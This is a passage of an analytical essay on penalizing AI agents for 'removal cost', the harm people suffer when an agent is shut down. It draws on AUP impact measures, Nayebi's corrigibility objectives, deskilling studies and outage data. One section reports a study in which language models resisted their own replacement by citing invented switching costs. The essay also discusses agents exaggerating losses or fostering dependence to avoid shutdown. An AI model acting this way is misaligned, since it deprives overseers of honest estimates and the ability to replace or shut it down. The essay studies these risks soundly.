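A more direct remedy is to put people into the formula and take the agent out. Let Aᵢ(s, a) be the most that people could achieve for goal i if the agent took action a in state s and then stayed off. The penalty would be:

loss(s, a) = the sum over all i of max(0, Aᵢ(s, ∅) − Aᵢ(s, a))

This unpublished formula combines AUP's set of goals with the stepwise penalty for lowering the fallback level, so the designer doesn't need people's true utility function. The last column of the table above shows the values it would give, divided by people's total of 16.

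When Turner first presented AUP, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an AI penalized for changing the utility people can attain would never help them do anything. That is right if the penalty counts gains or assumes that the agent keeps running, but this version penalizes only reductions in what people could do without the agent. Better service from a running agent doesn't change what they could do without it, and training the operators increases it, so the agent is penalized for neither.

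Calculating Aᵢ is much harder than calculating Qᵢ. The agents in the grid worlds had only five actions: moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. A utility's staff could respond to a shutdown in many ways, such as phoning a retired engineer, borrowing tanker trucks from the next town, or asking residents to boil their water. Turner said on AXRP that people's range of actions is hard to measure and raises problems he did not know how to deal with. As with reachability, a model would also have to predict what the staff would actually manage to do.

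The penalty depends only on the difference an action makes, which helps a little when the model is inaccurate. A model that overrates the operators by 20% in both forecasts also overstates the loss by 20%, and the designer can correct for that by lowering λ. But adjusting λ can't correct for a model that wrongly assumes the operators can work without manuals.

Turner suggested on AXRP that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task reward. For a water utility, these might be random combinations of pressure, purity and supply to each district. Such goals could protect an ability that managers forgot to list, such as supplying one district while another is under repair. They would still miss an ability that depends on something outside the format, such as the operators' good relations with the fire service.

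Scaling would penalize an agent more for making people dependent gradually than for doing it in one action. If the agent reduces people's total from 16 to 6 in one action, the scaled loss is 10/16, or about 0.63. If it does so in many small steps, each loss is divided by a smaller remaining total, and the scaled losses add up to about 0.98. A designer who wanted to penalize both equally could divide by a fixed number, such as the total on the day the agent arrived.

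Somebody also has to choose λ. On the AXRP podcast, Turner described the allowed impact as a knob that competing firms would be tempted to turn up too far. Firms would be even more tempted to weaken a penalty on dependence, because a vendor can profit from customers who can't leave.

### Plans that are dangerous to interrupt

In 2018 Turner listed properties that an impact measure should have. The one closest to removal cost is being *shutdown-safe*. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines this as penalizing plans that would have a high impact if people disabled the agent partway through. Turner's example is an agent that juggles bombs. If the agent is skilled enough never to drop one, the completed plan has little impact, but switching the agent off halfway would cause an explosion. Turner wanted to exclude such plans because people may need to shut the agent down, and because even a small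 mistake would be disastrous.

The agent juggling bombs has a high removal cost, and nearly all of it is erosion, since nobody would have been in danger if the agent had never started. But an agent can also cause erosion without leaving any plan unfinished. For example, if an agent runs a town's public utility and the last trained human operator retires, shutting the agent down would leave the town in trouble.

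Turner believed that AUP was shutdown-safe because the penalty compares worlds in which the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time, and doing nothing is much like being off. As evidence, he cited a grid world in which a dog walks back and forth between the agent and its goal. The agent avoided stepping into the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when it would no longer have to count the effect of standing there. AUP would also penalize the bombs, because an explosion destroys things that many auxiliary goals depend on. It would not penalize the operator's retirement if the agent could do the operator's job as soon as it resumed work.

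Turner also listed two open problems. One is that processes the agent has started may continue after it stops. The other is that some harmless plans begin with high-impact steps, which the agent would have to go to great lengths to avoid. For example, a surgeon has to cut a patient open before treating them, and the water agent has to remove the old pump before installing the new one. Shah doubted that people would want the requirement as Turner had phrased it, and Turner later stopped endorsing the list of requirements as a way to grade impact measures.

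For removal cost, the second problem looks manageable if the penalty accounts for how long the fallback level stays lowered. Suppose the designer assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutdown in any hour. Removing the old pump lowers the fallback level by 100 for one hour, for an expected loss of 0.01. Policy B lowers it by 30 for a year, for an expected loss of about 26. The agent would then replace the pump but keep the operators. But the designer has to fix the chance of shutdown in advance, because an agent that used its own forecast could reduce the penalty by making people too dependent on it to shut it down.

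### Whether an impact measure can ignore human values

Turner's list also required an impact measure to be independent of human values. He reasoned that impact measures are most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail, so a measure that relies on those values could fail at the same time.

Shah argued that a measure that is objective in this sense probably can't be both safe, preventing every catastrophic plan, and useful, letting the AI do worthwhile things. A penalty that forbids everything except inaction is objective and safe, but useless. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values has to treat the program the same way whether or not they do, so it either permits a catastrophe for people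 who care that much or blocks something harmless for everyone else.

Shah did not claim to have proved this. Turner replied that people had been wrong before about what impact measures couldn't do, and that two months of work by one person was too little to show that something was impossible. But on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna sided with Shah and recalled Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the bucket held something special to its owner rather than ordinary water.

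Removal cost shows this more directly, because its definition refers to people's values. Suppose two towns have identical water plants, agents and operators. In the first, every house has a good well and the plant only supplies ornamental fountains, while in the second, the plant is the only source of drinking water. If the operators leave, both plants change in the same way, but only the second town has become dangerously dependent. A measure based only on the plants would give both towns the same score.

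To distinguish the two towns, a designer needs to know what the water is for, but a penalty doesn't necessarily need a complete account of human values. Krakovna thought it wasn't very important for an impact measure to be neutral about values, and that a separate low-impact term might still be worth having because people could interpret it more easily than a single learned reward. An auditor could read a list of abilities an agent must leave intact and notice that firefighting is missing. The same omission would be much harder to find in a neural network that had learned to score everything at once.

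Turner's worry that the task reward and the penalty could fail together still applies to what the designer puts on the list. If the managers misunderstand how their town uses water, both could contain the same mistake.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives and uses AUP as one safeguard among several. In the one-round version of the game, the agent has a planned action and can wait for a human's approval, disable the off switch and act, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or turns it off. Neither sees the full state of the world, and the agent can send the human messages.

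| Rank | Term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting; −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true; −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the AUP penalty |
| 5 | Task | People's payoff, between −B and B |

Since the agent can't see the state, the fourth term uses its *belief*, a probability for each possible state. If b is the belief before a move and b′ the belief it predicts afterward, the penalty over k auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1, is:

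belief-based AUP = (1/k) × the sum over all i of |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a backup pump works and expects to be only 60% sure after its move. If this probability is one of three auxiliary utilities and the other two don't change, the penalty is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

This formula differs from the original AUP in two ways. It scores states directly, so a designer who wants to preserve abilities has to build them into the utilities uᵢ. Its no-op also leaves the world exactly as it was, whereas Turner and colleagues let the world keep changing without the agent. The penalty would therefore include changes that were going to happen anyway, such as a river rising after rain.

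The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall from first to last and meet three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest nonzero penalty the fourth term can produce. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 100, 50, 41, 40 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The smallest nonzero AUP penalty then lowers the agent's score by 40 × 0.1 = 4 points, while the best and worst task results differ by only 2 points.

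By Nayebi's Theorem 1, the best policy for such an agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and incurs no AUP penalty, and it pursues the task only within those limits. The proof is that replacing any move that breaks one of these rules with a compliant one raises the total score. With the weights above, waiting instead of acting gains at least 76 points, telling the truth instead of lying gains at least 40, and avoiding the penalty gains at least 2. The last gain assumes that the agent always has a truthful message available that brings the penalty to zero.

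Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning and planning. The chance of a violation is at most the total error multiplied by 1/76 + 1/40 + 1/2, or about 0.54. A total error of 0.1 would allow violations at most 5.4% of the time. Keeping the error that low is demanding, since the highest possible score in this example is 142.

None of this guarantees that people benefit. In a game Nayebi describes, the agent's action is worth −2 to people, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless overseer always approves the action. The agent follows every rule, but people still end up with −2. Nayebi therefore has to assume Carey and Everitt's caution condition separately, along with a vigilant overseer.

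### Whether the ranking limits removal cost

Removal cost builds up over time, so the many-round version of the game is more relevant. Nayebi adds a meter to this version that runs from 0 to 1 and represents gradual loss of human control. The designer assigns each action a risk, which raises the meter, and an agent counts as corrigible only if its moves raise the expected reading no more than doing nothing would. The designer could base the risk on how much an action weakens people's ability to cope without the agent, so that the meter measures the erosion of that ability.

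However, none of the five terms includes the meter. The proof that loss of control is unlikely assumes that the agent already meets the condition, and even then the result is weak. It shows that the chance of the meter ever passing a level x within T rounds is at most exp(−x²/2T), which is 99.6% for a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds.

Theorem 3, which covers many rounds, has other restrictive conditions. Unless the designer also caps the rewards, the proof requires a discount factor below one third at best, and below about 0.05 if the smallest AUP penalty is 0.1. At 0.05, the agent gives the next round only a twentieth of the weight of the present one, but a utility can take years to lose its operators. The guarantee that people benefit is informative only if the task is worth at least B in every round that goes well. Since B is also the most the task can be worth, the agent would have to deliver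 the maximum in each of those rounds, and the formula would then leave no room for error.

The terms themselves do little to keep removal cost down. An agent that waits for approval gives people a chance to stop it from deleting the manuals, but under policy B the operators leave without the agent proposing it. The second term keeps the switch working but doesn't limit how much people would lose by using it. The third keeps the agent from lying about people's dependence on it, but Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information.

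The task term includes people's payoff after a shutdown, so an agent that expects to be shut down has a small incentive to leave them able to cope. Nayebi also suggests an optional change that reduces this payoff as the control meter rises. But the task term has the lowest rank, and the incentive weakens as people become more dependent and less likely to use the switch.

The fourth term could do much more, because Nayebi leaves the choice of auxiliary utilities open, giving a working off switch and a preserved power supply as examples. A designer could add the operators' ability to run the plant with the agent off. The agent would then incur a penalty for reducing that ability, and also for improving it unless the designer counted only losses.

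This would need the same model of human abilities as the version of AUP that scores people directly, and great precision. Under policy B, the fallback level falls by 30% over two years, or about 0.04% a day. The fourth term would need a weight about 5,000 times the task's to outrank it at that rate, even with no other auxiliary utilities to dilute the penalty. An agent with that weight would give up any amount of useful work to prevent a single day's decline, while one with a much lower weight could run the plant every day as the operators' skills slowly disappeared.

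## Estimating the cost for AI systems in use

Penalizing an agent for erosion requires a figure for how well people would manage without it. A program can calculate that figure in a grid world, but people have to measure it in a hospital or a water utility, and the available methods measure different things. Studies that take AI away from its users and test them unaided can reveal erosion, as long as they also show how those people would have done if they had never used AI. Bans, outages and surveys can reveal removal cost, but not how much of it is due to erosion. None of this research was about shutdown penalties, so treating its results as removal costs and fallback levels goes beyond what the researchers claim.

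### Taking AI away from people who have used it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. In the practice sessions, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the control group and the GPT Tutor group 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

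A study of experienced doctors points to a similar loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software and in 25.3% of the 734 they did with it.

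A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they lost it. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the software, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it.

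The table converts these results into the quantities from the water example. For the mathematics trial, it sets the control group's score at 100 in both the practice sessions and the exam. For colonoscopy, it uses unadjusted detection rates and treats the rate before the software was introduced as the never-deployed level.

| Setting | Never deployed | With AI | AI removed | Removal cost | Erosion |
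|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT Base | 100 | 148 | 83 | 65 | 17 |
| Mathematics, GPT Tutor | 100 | 227 | About 100 | About 127 | About 0 |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Colonoscopy, Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Colonoscopy, Norway, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | −4.4 |

The two mathematics tools resemble policies B and E at the water utility. GPT Tutor has about twice the removal cost of GPT Base, but only GPT Base left students worse off than if they had never used it. A penalty on removal cost would therefore favor the more harmful tool. The removal costs are rough estimates, because practice problems and an exam are different tests and a school doesn't value practice scores for their own sake. The erosion figures avoid both problems, since every group took the same exam.

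In Poland, erosion was about twice the removal cost. Erosion can exceed removal cost only if the benefit of deployment is negative, and the doctors did find fewer adenomas with the software than before it arrived, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Comparing only the days with and without the software would have suggested that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the software's benefit in this way, because the doctors' unaided performance may already have declined. If so, the benefit reported in those trials was actually the removal cost.

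But the Polish result is reliable only if nothing else changed. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so patients may have been harmed less than the fall in the detection rate implies.

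Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish figure better describes the first days after a shutdown, and the Norwegian figure better describes the following months. The Norwegian trial had no group of doctors who never used the software, and its inexperienced doctors may have improved with practice anyway, which would hide some of any decline. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error allows for a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish study's best estimate.

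Other evidence on doctors is sparse. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection also did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Short experiments can give people AI at random and take it away without warning, so they resemble an abrupt shutdown more closely. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it for the last three. In the first experiment, those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in a control group. But the researchers had excluded people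 who couldn't solve basic problems, and the assistant may have helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which is probably the better estimate.

These losses appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, which is hardly enough time for people to forget skills they once had. Participants were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, and their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so some of the gap may come from reduced effort. The operators of a failing water plant would presumably try harder. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison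 doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss.

In both mathematics studies, much of the loss is probably learning that never took place. Researchers could miss this loss completely if they only compared people with their own earlier performance, because a student can improve over a term and still end up behind where they would have been without AI. The same problem arises with programmers who use AI to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which randomly assigned access to AI reduced programmers' mastery of an unfamiliar software library. To detect this kind of loss, researchers need a comparison group that keeps learning without AI.

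Researchers can study longer periods by giving up random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to AI with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent studying and the knowledge they gained from studying.

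### Bans and outages

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. The ban took a widely used AI system away from a whole country while its neighbors kept it, so researchers could estimate what people lost in the short run by comparing Italy with those neighbors.

Estimates for software developers disagree even about who was worse off. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian developers became about 50% less likely to publish a new software release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their activity didn't fall significantly. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose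 at the same time, so some of the lost time may have gone into getting around the ban.

The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed over 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to record any output on each of the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often produced faulty code, which novices had trouble detecting. For these developers, the removal cost in those first days would have been negative. Experienced developers slowed down a little on routine tasks such as debugging.

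Over a longer period, novices seem to have lost the most output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 users, losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and less experienced developers had gained the most productivity from using it. The researchers argue that four days is too short to see the effect because software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

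They also found that developers took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban. They interpret this as slower learning, which would mean ChatGPT had been making developers more capable. But a developer who writes in a new language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to do so alone, so the measure reflects what people can do with AI more than their fallback level.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that during the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the study's working paper also found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed others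 by about 8.7% during the ban. Share prices reflect investors' expectations for years ahead, so that figure includes their guesses about how long the ban would last and whether other bans would follow, and it counts only losses to shareholders.

All these studies measure removal cost, because they compare people who had just lost ChatGPT with people who still had it. None compares either group with people who had never used it. ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, so there had been little time for erosion, and most of the removal cost was probably lost benefit.

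In 2026, a government order interrupted access to much more capable systems. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone. On June 30, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again, but it restored Mythos 5 only to approved US organizations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

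A search in December 2026 found no study of how much users lost. Even a good study would show little about how much users depended on the models, since Anthropic had released them only days before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Most customers could presumably have gone back to the model they had used the week before, so they mainly lost an upgrade.

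### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can also ask people how much money they would want to give up AI. The economists Collis and Brynjolfsson have used this approach for free digital products, whose value doesn't show up in sales figures. They offer people a choice between keeping a product and giving it up for a stated sum, and vary the sum to find the lowest amount people will accept. In a 2025 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, they estimated the average for generative AI at $98 a month, or about $97 billion a year for all American users.

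This estimates removal cost as users see it. It doesn't separate the AI's benefit from the erosion of users' skills, because someone who has forgotten how to write a report unaided may ask for the same amount as someone who never could. It may also be too low, because people can overestimate how well they would cope without the AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the mathematics trial were too optimistic about what they had learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had just worked with AI rated their success in a later unaided round higher than people who had never had it, although they didn't reliably perform better.

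Users also leave out losses to other people. A doctor might give up polyp-detection software for a small sum even if patients would lose much more. Each user also imagines being the only one to give up AI, while colleagues keep it and can help. If everyone lost it at once, users would lose that help, but they would no longer be at a disadvantage against competitors who still had it.

Electricity planners price a similar loss when they decide how much backup capacity is worth paying for. They use the *value of lost load*, which is what customers lose for each unit of electricity they want but can't get. Analysts estimate it by surveying customers, or by dividing the value of what firms produce by the electricity they use. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated it at nearly £17,000 per megawatt-hour for British households and small businesses at peak times on a winter weekday, hundreds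 of times the usual wholesale price. The figure was several times higher for small businesses than for households.

A water utility could price the loss of its agent in the same way, with separate values for each kind of customer and length of interruption. If switching the agent off for a day leaves 500 village households without water for two hours, and each would want $5 an hour in compensation, the total loss is $5,000. That averages 25 cents across the utility's 20,000 customers, but the whole loss falls on the village households, at $10 each.

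### From a short outage to permanent removal

Multiplying the loss from a short outage by the length of a longer one would be a mistake. Under policy B in the water example, a one-month outage reduces the value of service from 13 to 5, a loss of 8. At that rate a ten-month outage would lose 80, but the actual loss is 60 because newly recruited operators bring the value back up to 10 after six months.

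A short outage can also lead researchers to underestimate the cost of removing an agent permanently. If its reservoirs are full, a plant might run for two days without its agent before anyone notices. Retired operators might come back for a week but not for a year. The Italian developers who published fewer releases for two days may have just postponed them, which they couldn't have done indefinitely. To estimate the cost of permanent removal, researchers would need data from outages of several lengths and some knowledge of how people would adapt.

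Losing one product also does less harm than losing every similar product. During the Italian ban, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, and many could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The estimates therefore correspond to the fallback level of 122 for a water utility that can install a competitor's agent, rather than the 70 for one with only human operators.

An average over a whole population understates how much the most dependent people lose. The 6.4% fall in productivity covers every developer in the sample, including those who had never opened ChatGPT. If only one in five had relied on it and the others lost nothing, productivity among those who relied on it would have fallen by 32%. Bertomeu and colleagues found larger losses among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper by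 Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, also reports that trading costs rose most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage. An overseer who sees only the average could underestimate both the harm from a shutdown and the resistance to it.

### The agent's own estimate

An agent that runs a plant may have more information than anyone else about what would go wrong without it, so an overseer might want to ask it. Evidence from language models suggests that the agent's answer could depend on whether it is the system that might be removed.

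In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about upgrading an AI system. In each one, a candidate system scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average than the current system. Every model judged each case twice with identical scores, once playing the current system and once playing the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing it but replacing it when playing the candidate. A model that considered the upgrade too small to be worth the trouble could say so both times without adding to the count.

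Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in more than 40% of cases. Reversal rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models in the role of the system in use often cited switching costs or operational risks that were not in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were in the role of the candidate. Switching costs are part of removal cost, so these models gave two different estimates of the same quantity.

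To find out which role distorted the answers, the researchers also asked the models to judge the cases as outsiders. The models' decisions as the candidate mostly matched their decisions as outsiders, but the most biased models often decided differently as the system in use. Reversals were most common when the improvement was below 2 points and either choice was easy to defend. They persisted in a version where the system in use was a known security risk that produced more malicious or vulnerable code, and one Qwen model reversed itself in 78% of those cases.

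The same Qwen model reversed itself in 77% of the ordinary cases, compared with 33% for a version trained to reason at length before answering. Telling the first version to accept replacement reduced its rate to 32%. But some of the reasoning models recognized that they were being tested, so their better scores may not carry over to real use. Migliarini and colleagues also caution that their scenarios are stylized and that the rate doesn't reveal a model's motives. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested and may behave differently.

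A low rate doesn't make an estimate reliable either. When the researchers used real benchmark results and identified each model by name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every other model in more than half of the trials, even by some with lower scores. An agent that readily agrees to its removal could wrongly tell a utility that the operators will cope without it.

The direction of bias in an agent's estimate would probably depend on how the estimate is used. An agent can make people reluctant to switch it off by exaggerating what they would lose. But if the designer subtracts the agent's estimate of erosion from its reward, the agent scores better by understating the loss. If the same estimate both informed shutdown decisions and set the penalty, the agent would have opposing incentives, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

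An overseer could ask a different model to estimate the cost of a shutdown, preferably one from another developer. In the tests with real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the researchers rated the Claude model's results as stronger. The overseer could also have the agent forecast the result of a shutdown before a real trial and reward it for accuracy. That would work only if the agent couldn't influence the trial to make its forecast come true.

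### Scheduled trials with the agent off

Managers can't infer how well people would perform without the agent from how well they perform with it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who performed better with AI tended to perform worse without it. The most direct way to find out is to switch the agent off at intervals and observe how people perform.

At the Polish colonoscopy centers, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. A utility could similarly run its plant without the agent on randomly chosen days. Comparing those days with ordinary ones would give the removal cost for a short outage. To estimate erosion, the utility would also need a stand-in for the never-deployed world, such as a similar plant that has never used an agent, or a group of operators who continue to work and train without one.

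The agent shouldn't know the trial dates in advance. Otherwise it could fill the reservoirs the night before or give the operators a detailed checklist, and the trial would overstate how well operators could handle a sudden shutdown. A few announced trials would still be useful for showing how much better people do when they have time to prepare.

The colonoscopy studies also suggest that one-day trials aren't enough. If people do badly at first because they have grown used to help, and then recover, a one-day trial will make permanent removal look worse than it is. Some trials should therefore last for weeks. Others should test rare but important jobs, such as flushing a contaminated tank, which might not come up in a quiet week.

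Regular trials would give operators practice, which might raise the fallback level the trials are meant to measure. That is welcome, but it means the results apply only to plants that hold such trials. The practice may also not be enough to keep skills from eroding. The Polish doctors regularly worked without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

Some shutdowns are too dangerous to try. The centers could switch their software off because colonoscopy without AI was already routine care, but a utility can't risk cutting off a hospital's water to learn how much the hospital would lose. The utility could shut off its AI in one district at a time, use a simple controller to regulate pressure, and end the trial if service falls below a set level. For the most serious failures, it would have to rely on simulators and drills, which are less convincing because everyone knows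 the danger isn't real.

Trials would also produce noisy results. Even with 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, the Polish researchers could only estimate that the decline was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. A water utility might hold just a few trials a year. If each trial measures the fallback level with a typical error of 10, on the scale where the never-deployed level is 100, two trials three months apart could easily show a rise under policy B, even though the level falls by about 4. After two years the level has fallen by 30, about twice the typical error in the difference between two trials, but most of the damage has already happened.

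A designer could use such results to set a penalty that is updated once or twice a year and lasts as long as people remain worse off than they would have been without the agent. These results couldn't support a separate penalty for each day's actions, because no trial could detect a daily loss of 0.04. The designer would still need a model to predict how each action affects the operators, and could use the trials to correct the model when its predictions are wrong.

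## Whether the penalty discourages useful work

Even if a utility could measure removal cost and erosion exactly, subtracting them from an agent's reward could backfire if the agent could most easily avoid the penalty by doing less for people. A town would miss a good water agent more than a mediocre one, so penalizing an agent for how much people would miss it seems to favor mediocrity.

### The objection

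The argument has four steps:

1. If an agent provides a useful ongoing service, people would miss it if it stopped.
2. Removal cost counts whatever people would miss.
3. So a penalty on removal cost is a penalty on useful service.
4. An agent that loses reward for useful service will provide less of it.

A dialysis machine illustrates the first three. Its patient would die without it, so its removal cost is about as high as possible. Penalizing the machine for that would mean penalizing it for keeping the patient alive.

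Ordinary impact penalties are less open to this objection. In the AXRP (2021) interview, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact that isn't necessary to achieve the agent's objective. A robot can deliver a box without breaking a vase, but a water agent can't improve the supply without giving people something they could lose if the agent were shut down.

### Penalizing the whole removal cost

In the water utility example, a designer could score each policy as follows:

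score = V_on − λ × removal cost

| Policy | V_on | V_off | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A: operators stay trained | 130 | 100 | 115 | 100 | 70 |
| B: operators drift away | 130 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| C: destroys the manuals | 130 | 40 | 85 | 40 | −50 |
| D: teaches the operators | 125 | 120 | 122.5 | 120 | 115 |
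| E: much better service | 160 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 40 |

At λ = 0.5, E scores highest, with 130. The penalty subtracts 30, so step 3 holds. But E's service is worth 60 more than idling, so the agent still gains 30 by providing it, and step 4 fails.

At λ = 1, V_on cancels out and the score equals the fallback level, so service in itself adds nothing. A and E both score 100, the same as an agent that never touches a pump. D scores highest, at 120, because the operators keep what it taught them.

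At λ = 2, the whole objection holds for ongoing service. Idling scores 100, while A scores 70 and E, which serves people best, scores 40. The agent could also raise its score by running the plant badly. If it kept the operators trained but delivered service worth only 60, its removal cost would be −40 and its score 140, higher than any in the table. A designer could prevent that by never letting the penalty fall below zero, but the agent would still score higher by idling than by improving the water.

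Splitting removal cost into benefit and erosion shows why 1 is the turning point:

score = V_never + (1 − λ) × benefit − λ × erosion

When λ is below 1, better service always raises the score. The penalty may still lead the agent to choose less valuable work, but this is a weaker objection. For example, D scores higher than E once λ passes about 0.64, even though D is worth 35 less than E with the agent running and only 20 more with it off.

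A weight below 1 can also be read as the chance of a shutdown. With λ at 0.05, the score is 95% of V_on plus 5% of V_off, which is what people can expect if there is a 5% chance that they will shut the agent down at the start of the ten months. Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that an agent plan as if it might stop working at any step would have a similar effect. A designer might set λ above the real chance of a shutdown, for example because overseers enjoy the agent's benefits too much to stop it when they should. But a weight above 1 is hard to justify, because it would correspond to a probability above 100%.

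The turning point is 1 only because the example measures reward and removal cost in the same units and subtracts the cost once. Lindner and colleagues note that λ generally also has to convert the penalty into the units of the reward. How often the designer applies the penalty matters just as much. Under E, people get 6 a month more than they would have without the agent. If the designer subtracted λ times the removal cost every month, with that cost always covering the next ten months, the agent would lose 60λ a month, and any λ above 0.1 would make idling the better choice.

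### Continuing service and lasting transfers

A penalty on removal cost favors work that stays useful after the agent is shut down. Suppose the agent has a spare week and can either fine-tune the pumps, which would be worth 10 to people only while the agent is running, or write a repair manual, which would be worth 6 whether it is running or not. The tuning raises V_on by 10 and the score by 10 × (1 − λ). The manual raises both V_on and V_off by 6, so the score also rises by 6. At λ = 0.5 the tuning adds 5 to the score, so the agent writes the manual.

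Step 1 of the objection also doesn't cover tools and training, because people keep a tool or a skill after the agent is gone. An agent that designs a better filter and hands over the drawings could do a lot of good with a removal cost near zero.

This preference could help where a vendor would otherwise neglect training because it profits from customers who can't leave. But some services, such as pressure control, can't be stored for later use, and a town that never needs to shut its agent down would be better off with the tuned pumps than with the manual.

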